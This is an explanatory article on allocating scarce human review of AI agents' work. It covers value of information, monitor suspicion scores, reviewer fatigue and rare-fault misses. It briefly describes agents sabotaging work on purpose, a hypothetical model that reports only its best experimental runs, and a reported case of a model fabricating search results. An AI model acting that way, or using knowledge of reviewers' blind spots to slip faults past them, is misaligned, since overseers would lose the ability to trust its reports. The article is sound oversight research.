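# Directing scarce human review of AI work by risk and value of information

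## Why can't people review everything that AI agents produce?

Directing human review of AI work means deciding which outputs a person will check when there are more than people have time to check. The problem has grown with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks largely on their own. They write and run code, set up experiments, and read and report the results. One person can start dozens of agents in an afternoon, but the number of people who must vouch for the work is about the same as before, and they read no faster. Airports and hospitals have had a similar problem for decades, and much of what researchers know about how well people check things comes from research in those settings.

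The volume of AI work is easiest to see in code. By June 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that entered Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Kwa (2026), writing at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that coding agents had multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by a smaller factor, something over two. That estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. The eightfold figure is the better guide to reviewers' workload, because a line of code takes time to read whether or not it advanced the research.

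Agents also do safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that devise and run extra training to correct known failings in a model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks can score that work, but much other safety research has no such benchmark, so a person has to read and judge the result. Human judgement is also the usual check outside research. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output.

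### The arithmetic of scarcity

Suppose a research team's agents produce 1,000 items a day. (All numbers in this example are invented.) An *item* is one unit of AI work that a person could review, such as an answer, a code change, an experiment report or an agent's full record of a task. A *fault* is anything in an item that a competent review should catch, and the *base rate* is the share of items that contain a fault. At a base rate of 2%, 20 of the 1,000 items are faulty.

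A careful review takes 20 minutes. Five people can each review for six hours a day, so the team's *review budget* is 30 hours a day, or 90 items. Checking everything would take 333 hours a day, the full reviewing time of 56 people. The team could hire, but it cannot double the number of people able to judge an experiment report the way it can double the agents' output by starting more agents.

If the team draws its 90 items by lot, they will contain 1.8 faulty ones on average. Suppose it also has a *monitor*, an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads every item and gives each a *suspicion score*, a number for how likely the item is to contain a fault. People then review only the items that score above a *cut-off*, which the team sets so that 90 items clear it. *Recall* is the share of all faults that the monitor picks out. At 60% recall the pile on the reviewers' desks holds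 12 of the day's 20 faulty items. The *catch rate* is the chance that a person who reviews a faulty item notices the fault, and at 70% the day's work comes to

20 faulty items × 0.60 recall × 0.70 catch rate = 8.4 faults caught.

Of the 11.6 faults that are missed, 8 are in items nobody reviewed and 3.6 are in items a reviewer checked. Choosing better which items to review can help only with the 8, and reviewing them more accurately can help only with the 3.6.

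The pile also includes 78 items with nothing wrong in them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the example of computer security, where analysts face thousands of automated alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. A person still has to decide what each automated flag means.

A more accurate agent does not necessarily need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For the team in the example, that difference would be 96 items a day, more than its entire review budget.

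One response is to have an AI judge screen the work before people see it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this as a system of queues, where the judge sends bad work back for revision and people review whatever passes. When reviewers are the bottleneck, screening increases the number of tasks finished because people spend less time on work they would have rejected. When the AI workers are the bottleneck, screening can reduce that number because the judge also rejects some good work, and the needless revisions crowd out new tasks. But in this model a person still has to approve every finished item, which a team of five can't do with 1,000 items a day.

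Many software projects already accept AI-assisted code without reviewing all of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when contributors had no earlier ownership of the code and had worked with an AI, projects merged about 80% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) without explicit review. Newcomers who wrote their own code got more feedback than anyone else. *LGTM Characteristics of Auto Merged LLM based Agentic PRs* (2026) makes the practice look less careless. The changes that projects merge automatically tend to be small and focused, maintainers are warier of changes that delete existing code, and mature projects mostly refuse to merge agents' work automatically. In effect, these maintainers already follow a *review rule*, a procedure that decides which items get a human reader.

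### Honest errors and deliberate bad work

The definition of a fault covers both honest errors and deliberate bad work. An agent may misread a log file, test on the wrong data or claim more than its results support. It might also do bad work on purpose because it is pursuing an aim its users do not share. The arithmetic above counts both kinds of fault the same, but a review rule affects them differently. If the team stops reading changes to documentation and the agent finds out, deliberate faults there might become more frequent, but honest errors will not.

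Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, unintentional errors by AI agents doing safety research could lead people to declare a dangerous model safe. Training on human approval, they reason, removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. In one of their examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human reviewer would be unlikely to look for. And because copies of one model share their training, they may all make the same mistake, so ten agreeing reports are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

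Few measurements support this argument so far. If it is right, the share of human mistakes a reviewer catches will overstate the share of agents' mistakes they would catch. The distinction is also slightly less sharp than the argument suggests, because honest errors do adapt to reviewers over months of training, though not to this week's review rule.

### Reviewers and rare faults

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on how often there are problems to find, although the example treated it as fixed at 70%.

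In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, observers looked for tools among other semi-transparent objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The usual explanation, summarised in Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who seldom see a target want stronger evidence before they report one and give up sooner on images that seem empty. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports eye-tracking results that fit this explanation, with searchers looking at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Trying harder does not seem to help much, since people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect, according to Wolfe in Scientific American's *Why We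 Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

The best evidence that experts miss more targets when targets are rare, even in their ordinary work, comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists who shared the reading missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The comparison is not clean, because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. But one would expect people to be more careful when they think the patients are real, and the radiologists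 missed fewer cancers in the experiment.

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in professional baggage screeners as well. The screeners worked through several sets of images with few banned objects, then one set with many, then another with few. Hopkin recounts in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that they did better on the set with many and kept some of that improvement when banned objects became rare again. Few other remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe's group had tried in earlier experiments, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

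Adding reviewers per item can make the results worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous images, and a majority vote among seven students missed more. If each voter is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. When 25% of the images showed cancerous cells, most individual answers were right, and voting helped.

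Rarity does not increase misses in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. If so, rarity would have little effect on whether reviewers catch obvious faults but would still make them more likely to miss subtle ones.

All of these experiments used pictures, and following an experiment report is slower and more deliberate than spotting a wrench, so the size of the effect in AI review is a guess. If the effect does carry over, the monitor in the example should also help reviewers catch a larger share of the faults in the items they review, because 12 of the 90 items it selects (13%) contain faults, compared with 2% of randomly chosen items.

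That advantage may not extend to unusual faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection seemed to depend on how rare each kind was, so seeing many ordinary bugs may not prepare a reviewer for an unusual one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans, and four of the 24 reported it.

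### Approval without scrutiny

The volume of work also wears reviewers down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation", in which people come to trust automated output too much, approve repeated requests by reflex, and gradually lose the skills they need for oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens to users of its coding agent who must click "approve" before each command.

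Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users approve without checking, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers on real projects may well do better, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these requests. The same users who approve 97% of requests reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests they still read when the question seems worth reading.

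Reviewers with more time and a fuller view of the task also miss a great deal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, with advanced programmers fixing 57% and beginners 17%. In 79% of the misses, the programmer had rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have flagged most of the bad reviews. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of that gap must be the time spent on the repair. A visible failure made programmers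 more alert only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after one, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though these samples are small.

A similar pattern appears over months, but it is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code in open-source projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, mainly because commenting declined, but they concede that the agents may have improved. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so the drop in comments does not really settle which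 explanation is right.

### When more reviewing catches less

Suppose the five reviewers in the example handle twice as many items in the same hours, spending ten minutes on each instead of twenty, and their catch rate drops from 70% to 30%. The monitor selects the highest-scoring items first, so the second 90 items contain fewer faults than the first 90, and recall rises only from 60% to 75%.

| How the team chooses | Items reviewed | Minutes each | Faulty items among them | Catch rate | Faults caught |
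|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 90 | 20 | 1.8 | 70% | 1.3 |
| By lot | 180 | 10 | 3.6 | 30% | 1.1 |
| By monitor | 90 | 20 | 12 | 70% | 8.4 |
| By monitor | 180 | 10 | 15 | 30% | 4.5 |

The team reviews twice as many items but catches fewer faults. If it picks items at random, doubling the number reviewed reduces the faults caught only when the catch rate falls below 35%, half its previous value. If it uses the monitor to pick them, a catch rate below 56% is enough to reduce the total, because the extra items are less likely to contain faults. The better the monitor, the less the team gains by reviewing more items faster.

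Whether a real catch rate would fall that far depends on how much a reviewer can find in the first few minutes. Someone with ten minutes who needs eight to work out what an experiment did has two left to find the fault. Spreading attention thinly works better when checking can find errors from the start. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against company accounts by looking up one line at a time. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Nine lookups on one faulty draft therefore catch one error, while one lookup on each of nine faulty drafts catches almost three on average. Unlike reading a research report, though, looking up a line in a table takes no preparation.

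Reviewing more items can reduce the total number of faults caught when the extra items take time or care away from reviews that would otherwise have gone well. Tiredness alone doesn't reduce the total, because a reviewer who catches 17% of faults early in the day and 5% later still adds a little to it with each further item.

A team that cannot review everything can use four signals to choose which items to review. Suspicion is the monitor's estimate of how likely an item is to contain a fault. Stakes are the harm that would follow if the team accepted a faulty item. Uncertainty is how unsure a model is of its own answer, which may appear as a stated probability or as different answers when the question is repeated. Disagreement occurs when several models give different answers to the same question.

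## What is a single review worth?

A review is useful when it changes what a team does with an item. The *value of information* estimates that usefulness before the review. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first, minus the value of the resources used to learn it. It depends on both the chance of a fault and the harm the fault would do, so it can rank items differently than either would alone.

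Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the method in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He objected to measuring information by probabilities alone, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication does. On Shannon's measure, news of a bankruptcy and news of an unusual dinner carry the same amount of information if the two events were equally likely.

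Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which brings an expected profit of 27/96. Howard imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknowns before the company bids. Learning its own costs would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid has only twice the range, but knowing it is much more useful because the company can bid just below the rival whenever the contract is worth having. No real investigation can beat a clairvoyant, so these figures are also the most the company should pay to investigate each unknown. For example, it should not pay an accountant more than 1/96 to study its costs.

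### Accepting, rejecting or reviewing

Suppose an item contains a fault with probability *p*. Accepting a faulty item costs the team *H*. Rejecting a sound one costs *R*, the price of redoing the work or going without it. If nobody reviews the item, accepting it has an expected loss of *pH* and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*, and a sensible team picks whichever is smaller. A perfect review removes that loss completely. If the review costs *q*, its value is therefore

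min(*pH*, (1 − *p*)*R*) − *q*.

Linköping University's lecture slides *The value of information* give the general rule that perfect information is worth the expected loss of the best action available without it.

Take *H* = 100 and *R* = 10, in hundreds of dollars. The table leaves out the cost of the review.

| Chance of a fault | Loss if accepted unread | Loss if rejected unread | Value of a perfect review | Value at a 70% catch rate | Value of a perfect review if nobody may reject unread |
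|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1/11 (about 0.09) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |

The most suspicious item is the least worth reviewing, because the team can reject it unread and be wrong only one time in ten. Wrongly rejecting it costs 10, so the expected cost is 1. If a review also costs 1, even a perfect one has no net benefit. Reviews are worth most when accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. This happens at *p* = *R*/(*H* + *R*), which is 1/11 here.

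*R* may be quite small for AI agents, since an agent can often redo a task with just some extra computing and a delay. If *R* were 1 instead of 10, the peak would move down to a fault probability of about 1%, and no review would be worth more than 1. People would then mostly review items that look nearly fine. Rerunning a task only helps if the second attempt is likely to be better, and a model that misinterpreted a task once may do so again.

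The ranking changes if nobody may reject an item unread, either because a company insists that only people discard work or because the code is already running. The team must then accept whatever it doesn't review, so a perfect review is worth *pH* − *q* and the 90% item comes first. If the stakes are also equal, ranking by *pH* is the same as ranking by suspicion. So reading the most suspicious items first makes sense when discarding them is impossible or would lose a lot, and much less sense when it would lose little.

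Two of the inputs are hard to get. *H* requires an estimate of the stakes, and *p* has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. A monitor's suspicion score may not be calibrated.

### Reviewers who miss things

Howard mentions that clairvoyants may be imperfect, through incompetence or dishonesty. Suppose a reviewer notices a fault with probability *k*, the catch rate, and never objects to sound work. After a clean review the team can still accept or reject, so the review is worth

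min(*pH*, (1 − *p*)*R*) − min(*p*(1 − *k*)*H*, (1 − *p*)*R*) − *q*.

For an item that the team would otherwise have accepted, this comes to *kpH* − *q*, the perfect value scaled down by the catch rate. For an item that it would otherwise have rejected, a review has value only if it is reliable enough for a clean result to change the team's decision. At a catch rate of 70%, a clean result no longer does so once the chance of a fault reaches 25%. If the chance is 30%, accepting the item after a clean review would still have an expected loss of 9, against 7 for rejecting it. The team would reject the item whatever the reviewer reported, so it may as well skip the review.

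False alarms matter most for items that are probably fine. If reviewers wrongly reject a share *f* of sound items and the team follows their verdicts, a review is worth (1 − *p*)*fR* less. With *f* at 10%, reviewing the 2% item is worth 0.4 instead of 1.4, while reviewing the 9% item is still worth 5.5.

A reviewer also has to know something the monitor does not. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal as the extra payoff an ideal decision-maker could get by adding it to what existing decisions already reveal. The paper applies this measure to chest X-rays, deepfake detection and predictions of reoffending, and finds that AI models of similar accuracy could differ in how much they added to human judgement. The same measure can be used for what a human reviewer adds to an AI monitor. A person who reads only the summary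 the monitor read, and looks for the same warning signs, may be accurate and still add very little.

The cost *q* includes the reviewer's wages, the time taken from another item, and the added fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling, without tests on people, that a system that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day can therefore have a worse outcome than one that sends five.

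All these formulas also treat a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10. A team that wants to give rare disasters extra weight needs a different measure. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* warns that a common choice, the expected increase in utility, can mislead when comparing information from different decisions.

### Choosing among many items

The review budget in the earlier example was 30 hours (1,800 minutes) a day. If some items take longer to check than others, the team should compare reviews by value per minute. Three 20-minute reviews worth 6 each are better than one 60-minute review worth 10, because they add up to 18 in the same hour.

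Choosing the set of items with the highest total value that fits into a fixed review time is called the knapsack problem. Finding the exact answer can take a lot of computing when there are many items. The usual shortcut, called the greedy method, is to sort the items by value per minute and review them in order until time runs out.

Greedy ranking can go badly wrong when one review would fill most of the budget. Suppose a reviewer has an hour left and must choose between a 10-minute check worth 3 and a 60-minute audit worth 12. The check has the higher value per minute, but doing it leaves too little time for the audit. The greedy total falls short of the best possible total by less than the value of the first item that does not fit. When a day holds about 90 reviews of similar length, that value is roughly 1% of the total, and when all reviews take equally long, greedy ranking is optimal.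 Errors in the estimates of *p* and *H* will usually cause a much larger loss.

A reviewer can also check an item partially instead of fully or not at all. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) compares the allocation of oversight to "water-filling", Shannon's method for dividing power among communication channels. Under this approach, a reviewer puts effort where it improves quality most, and leaves an item when another ten minutes on it would improve quality less than ten minutes on the next one. But a reviewer who applies this rule minute by minute could give up too early on a research report that takes several minutes to understand.

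The value of several checks together is not always the sum of their separate values. Two checks that each catch half of all faults catch 75% together if they are independent, but only half if they catch the same ones. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler for the independent case. If check *k* has strength *s*ₖ, the scheduler tries to maximise 1 − ∏(1 − *s*ₖ) within its budget. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the problem is again a small knapsack, and a greedy ranking by gain per unit of budget used is good enough.

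When items arrive one at a time, a review used in the morning is not available in the afternoon. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studies officials who can override a default decision only a limited number of times, and treats each case as a choice between using an override and saving it. Suppose a reviewer has one review left and two more items will arrive, and the value of reviewing each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Waiting for the last item brings 5 on average, so the reviewer should review the first only if doing so is worth more than 5. With three items to come, the threshold for the first rises to 6.25. A fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for how many items are still to come, so it tends to use up the budget early on busy days and leave some of it unspent on quiet ones.

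The team may also have to learn the values as it goes. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a method that uses each human label both to correct the AI's estimates and to decide where the next label should go. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. The method was designed to make estimates accurate, not to catch faults, but the results suggest the gain over an even split can be small.

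### Faults that reviewers can repair

Finding a fault helps only if somebody can do something about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, include this in a score for ranking AI-written answers:

review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*.

Here *r* is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, *h* is the severity of the error, *q* is the cost of the review, and *c* is how readily a reviewer could correct the error from the available evidence. If *c* stands in for the catch rate *k*, the score is *kpH* per unit of cost, where *kpH* is the value of reviewing an item that the team would otherwise accept. The score does not account for the option of rejecting an answer unread.

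The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained planted errors of five kinds. Park and colleagues set *c* by hand for each kind, from 1.00 for an altered number, which a reviewer can correct from the table, down to 0.09 for a claim that overstates its scope. One queue ranked the answers by risk alone. Another ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by estimates of repairability and severity. Each queue allowed 144 reviews.

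The two queues left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed, 0.605 for risk and 0.600 for review value, because nearly every answer in both queues was wrong and 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers. But about 43 of the wrong answers in the risk queue were repairable under the benchmark's rules, compared with 102 in the review-value queue. After repairs, 0.881 of all wrong answers remained with the risk queue and 0.716 with the review-value queue. Random selection would have left 0.911. Ranking by risk therefore found about twice as many wrong answers as random selection would have, but led to only about 11 more repairs.

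Half of the answers were wrong, which is far from normal, but Park and colleagues also tried lower rates. When only 5% of answers were wrong, the review-value queue still did better after repairs (0.551 against 0.632). The hand-set repair values are a more serious weakness. Adding 0.2 to them removes the advantage, leaving 0.888 of wrong answers against 0.881 for risk alone.

The result also depends on what counts as success. The benchmark gives no credit for withdrawing a wrong answer that the reviewer cannot correct. If it did, the two queues would do about equally well, since they found about the same number of wrong answers. The review-value queue also left more harm in place when the benchmark weighted errors by severity (0.668 against 0.549), because the most severe errors tended to be hard to repair. It reviewed none of the overstated claims. This would serve a team checking safety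 research badly, since the team needs to find reports that claim too much, and withdrawing such a report is a good response. The factor *c* is still worth including if it stands for the chance that a review leads to any useful action, including withdrawal.

### Which part of an item to read

A reviewer can also save time by checking only part of an item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided the review of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI model scored all ten, and a selection rule chose a few to supplement with human judgement. A statistical model then combined the scores to predict the average rating the paper's reviewers gave.

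The best simple rule multiplies two quantities: how strongly the human judgement of an aspect bears on the final rating, once the AI's scores are taken into account, and how much of that judgement the AI's scores fail to predict. A person can add a lot when the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark, but little when it marks every paper too generously and still puts them in the right order, because a constant error is easy to subtract.

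Predictions using human judgements on three of the ten aspects were about as accurate as those using human judgements on all ten. With scores from GPT-5-mini, the average error was 0.475 rating points with three aspects and 0.481 with ten, compared with about 0.70 for the AI's scores alone. Choosing aspects by importance alone did worse than the combined rule, and significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the human were likely to disagree most also did worse than the combined rule.

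This does not show that people could do 70% less work. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper before judging any aspect of it. The match also looks better than it would in practice, because they used another AI model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, and the same reviews supplied the ratings to be predicted. When they predicted other reviewers' ratings instead, three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between the AI alone and the full set of scores.

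The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done just as well. The rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, which is too few to learn its importance from. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such rarely discussed aspects, whatever the rule selects. Reviews of AI research would need the same safeguard against missing rare and serious faults, since the past reviews used to train a rule will contain few examples of them.

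### Agents competing for one person's attention

Agents also take up human attention by asking questions while they work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as customer-service agents, with simulated users and a fixed limit on the number of questions. It measured how well the agents did the task and how much attention they demanded. The attention score rises with each question, and rises more if the question is hard to read or not worth asking.

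Limiting agents to one to three questions reduced the attention they required by 36% to 73%, and they kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. The reward percentages somewhat overstate how well the limits worked, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward. Of the extra reward that came from asking, agents kept 49% with a limit of one question, 71% with two and 80% with three.

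Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate based on the value of information, adapted from Dong, Hu and colleagues' *Value of Information* (2026). Before each question, the agent listed up to five things the user might mean, gave each a probability, and estimated how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely one. It asked only if the expected rise was large enough. Under the same budgets, three models with this gate asked about as often as agents without it, but an AI judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower on a 100-point scale, and they earned 4.6 points less reward for the same amount of user attention.

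The gate did not really calculate the value of information, so its poor result is weak evidence against using it. The gate measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty and ignored how much the answer would improve the result, an omission Howard had criticised in 1966. Its estimates had no correlation with the judge's ratings of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that they tested only their own adaptation, with one threshold. Still, an AI system's estimate of what a review is worth can do worse than a simple limit, so a team should compare such estimates with real outcomes before using them to set the queue. A plainer check worked better. Agents compared each question with a record of what the user had already told them and dropped those they could answer themselves, which cut the attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward.

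*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers several agents that share access to one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. The paper proves that no score calculated separately for each task always puts the tasks in the right order.

Their example has three tasks. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100, against 6.135 for starting with B. Now add task C, which costs 0.5 per period and which only the person can resolve. Answering B first is now better, at 7.360 against 7.650, because A's agent will probably solve its own problem in the meantime and leave the person free for C.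 Nothing about A or B has changed, so a method that scores each task on its own could not produce both orders.

Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking. A version that ignored the delays between tasks averaged only 1.24% above the optimum, but its worst case was 21% above. With 48 tasks, accounting for the delays reduced the cost by 12.1%. Scoring items one by one is therefore a reasonable start for a short queue but gets worse as the queue grows. The simulations assume that every answer is correct and that the agents have accurate estimates of their chances of success, so savings in practice are likely to be smaller.

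The example is a reason for reviewers to first review items that only a person can settle, and to hold back even urgent items if a test or a second run might settle them.

### What one catch teaches about other copies

Reviewing one AI agent's work often affects more than the item under review, because a thousand agents may all be copies of one model. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a newsletter article from Cybernetic Forests, makes this point about an incident involving "1,200 agents", which were one model run 1,200 times. If a reviewer finds that one copy has misreported an experiment, the team has reason to doubt similar reports from all the other copies.

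This can be worth far more than the single catch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a habit of running an experiment several times and reporting only the best result. If it has the habit, 40% of its reports have this fault; otherwise none do. The team has 200 such reports waiting, with *H* = 100, *R* = 10 and a catch rate of 70%. Each report has a 2% chance of being faulty, so the team would accept them all unread, and reviewing one is worth 1.4 by the earlier formula.

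The review has a 1.4% chance of finding the fault. If it does, the team knows about the habit, and each of the other 199 reports now has a 40% chance of being faulty. Accepting one of these has an expected loss of 40, compared with 6 for rejecting it. Rejecting all 199 reduces the expected loss by 6,766, and 1.4% of that is about 95. The review is worth about 96 in total, nearly 70 times its value for the single report.

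The extra value falls quickly as clean reviews accumulate. After ten, the chance that the model has the habit is about 0.2%, and an eleventh review is worth less than 4, so the reviewer would do better to move on to another model or another kind of task. A ranking that scores items separately would not reflect this drop, since all 200 reports look the same. It would also undervalue some items that the team will reject anyway. An item with a 90% chance of a fault may not be worth reviewing for its own sake, but if it is the first of its kind, knowing what went wrong could change how the team treats the next hundred.

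All of this depends on faults being shared. If each error were independent, reviewers who caught one would learn nothing about the other reports. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* also warns that agreement among copies is poor evidence because the copies share weaknesses. Those shared weaknesses make one confirmed fault strong evidence that other reports have it too.

The team usually will not know at first whether it has found a habit or an accident. Suppose 1% of reports would contain a similar error even without the habit. Catching one error then raises the probability of the habit from 5% to about 68%, and the chance of a fault in each remaining report to about 27%. That is still too high to accept the reports unread, but a few more reviews would probably show whether the model has the habit, and might save a lot of sound work.

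Faults that look deliberate need particular care. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action is not enough to establish bad intent, and lists alarming cases that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one case, which Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results. A team that withdraws all of a model's work after one such discovery may be reacting to a badly worded instruction or a broken tool. Finding the cause can take much longer than the original review, but the team then knows which of the other reports to distrust.

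## How well does ranking by suspicion score work when nobody is trying to beat it?

Ranking by suspicion score can let reviewers skip most of the reading and still find most of what they are looking for. The best evidence comes from cancer screening and literature searches, where nothing under review reacts to the ranking. How much a team gains depends on how rare faults are and how well the monitor separates very suspicious items from mildly suspicious ones.

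### From scores to a queue

The monitor scores every item, and people review from the highest score down until the review budget runs out. Ranking by value of information gives the same order if all items have equal stakes, the team must accept whatever it does not review, and a higher score means a higher chance of a fault.

Ranking does not require calibrated scores, because the review queue uses only their order. Suppose a monitor gives 0.9 to items that are faulty one time in fifty and 0.8 to items that are faulty one time in a hundred. Both scores greatly overstate the chance of a fault, but they still put the items more likely to be faulty first.

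But ranking only helps if the scores differ. Some models give almost every item a score very close to 0 or 1. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, point out that when scores differ only in the seventh decimal place, it is unclear how the ranking differs from a random order. If a monitor gives 3,000 items the top score and people can review only 90, the team has to choose the 90 at random.

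### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of items a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor guide when faults are rare. If one item in 10,000 is faulty, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about software that selects relevant articles for medical reviews, where people typically include around 3% of the articles they screen. Vendors still advertise accuracy. *WHICH ARTICLES STILL NEED HUMAN EYES?* (Dhas, Govindarajaperumal and colleagues) describes a product that scores articles from 0 to 10. When people checked only the articles that scored 10, an average of 14% of the total, accuracy averaged 94%. If 3% of articles are relevant, rejecting every article unread would be 97% accurate. The paper does not report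 what share of the relevant articles the product found.

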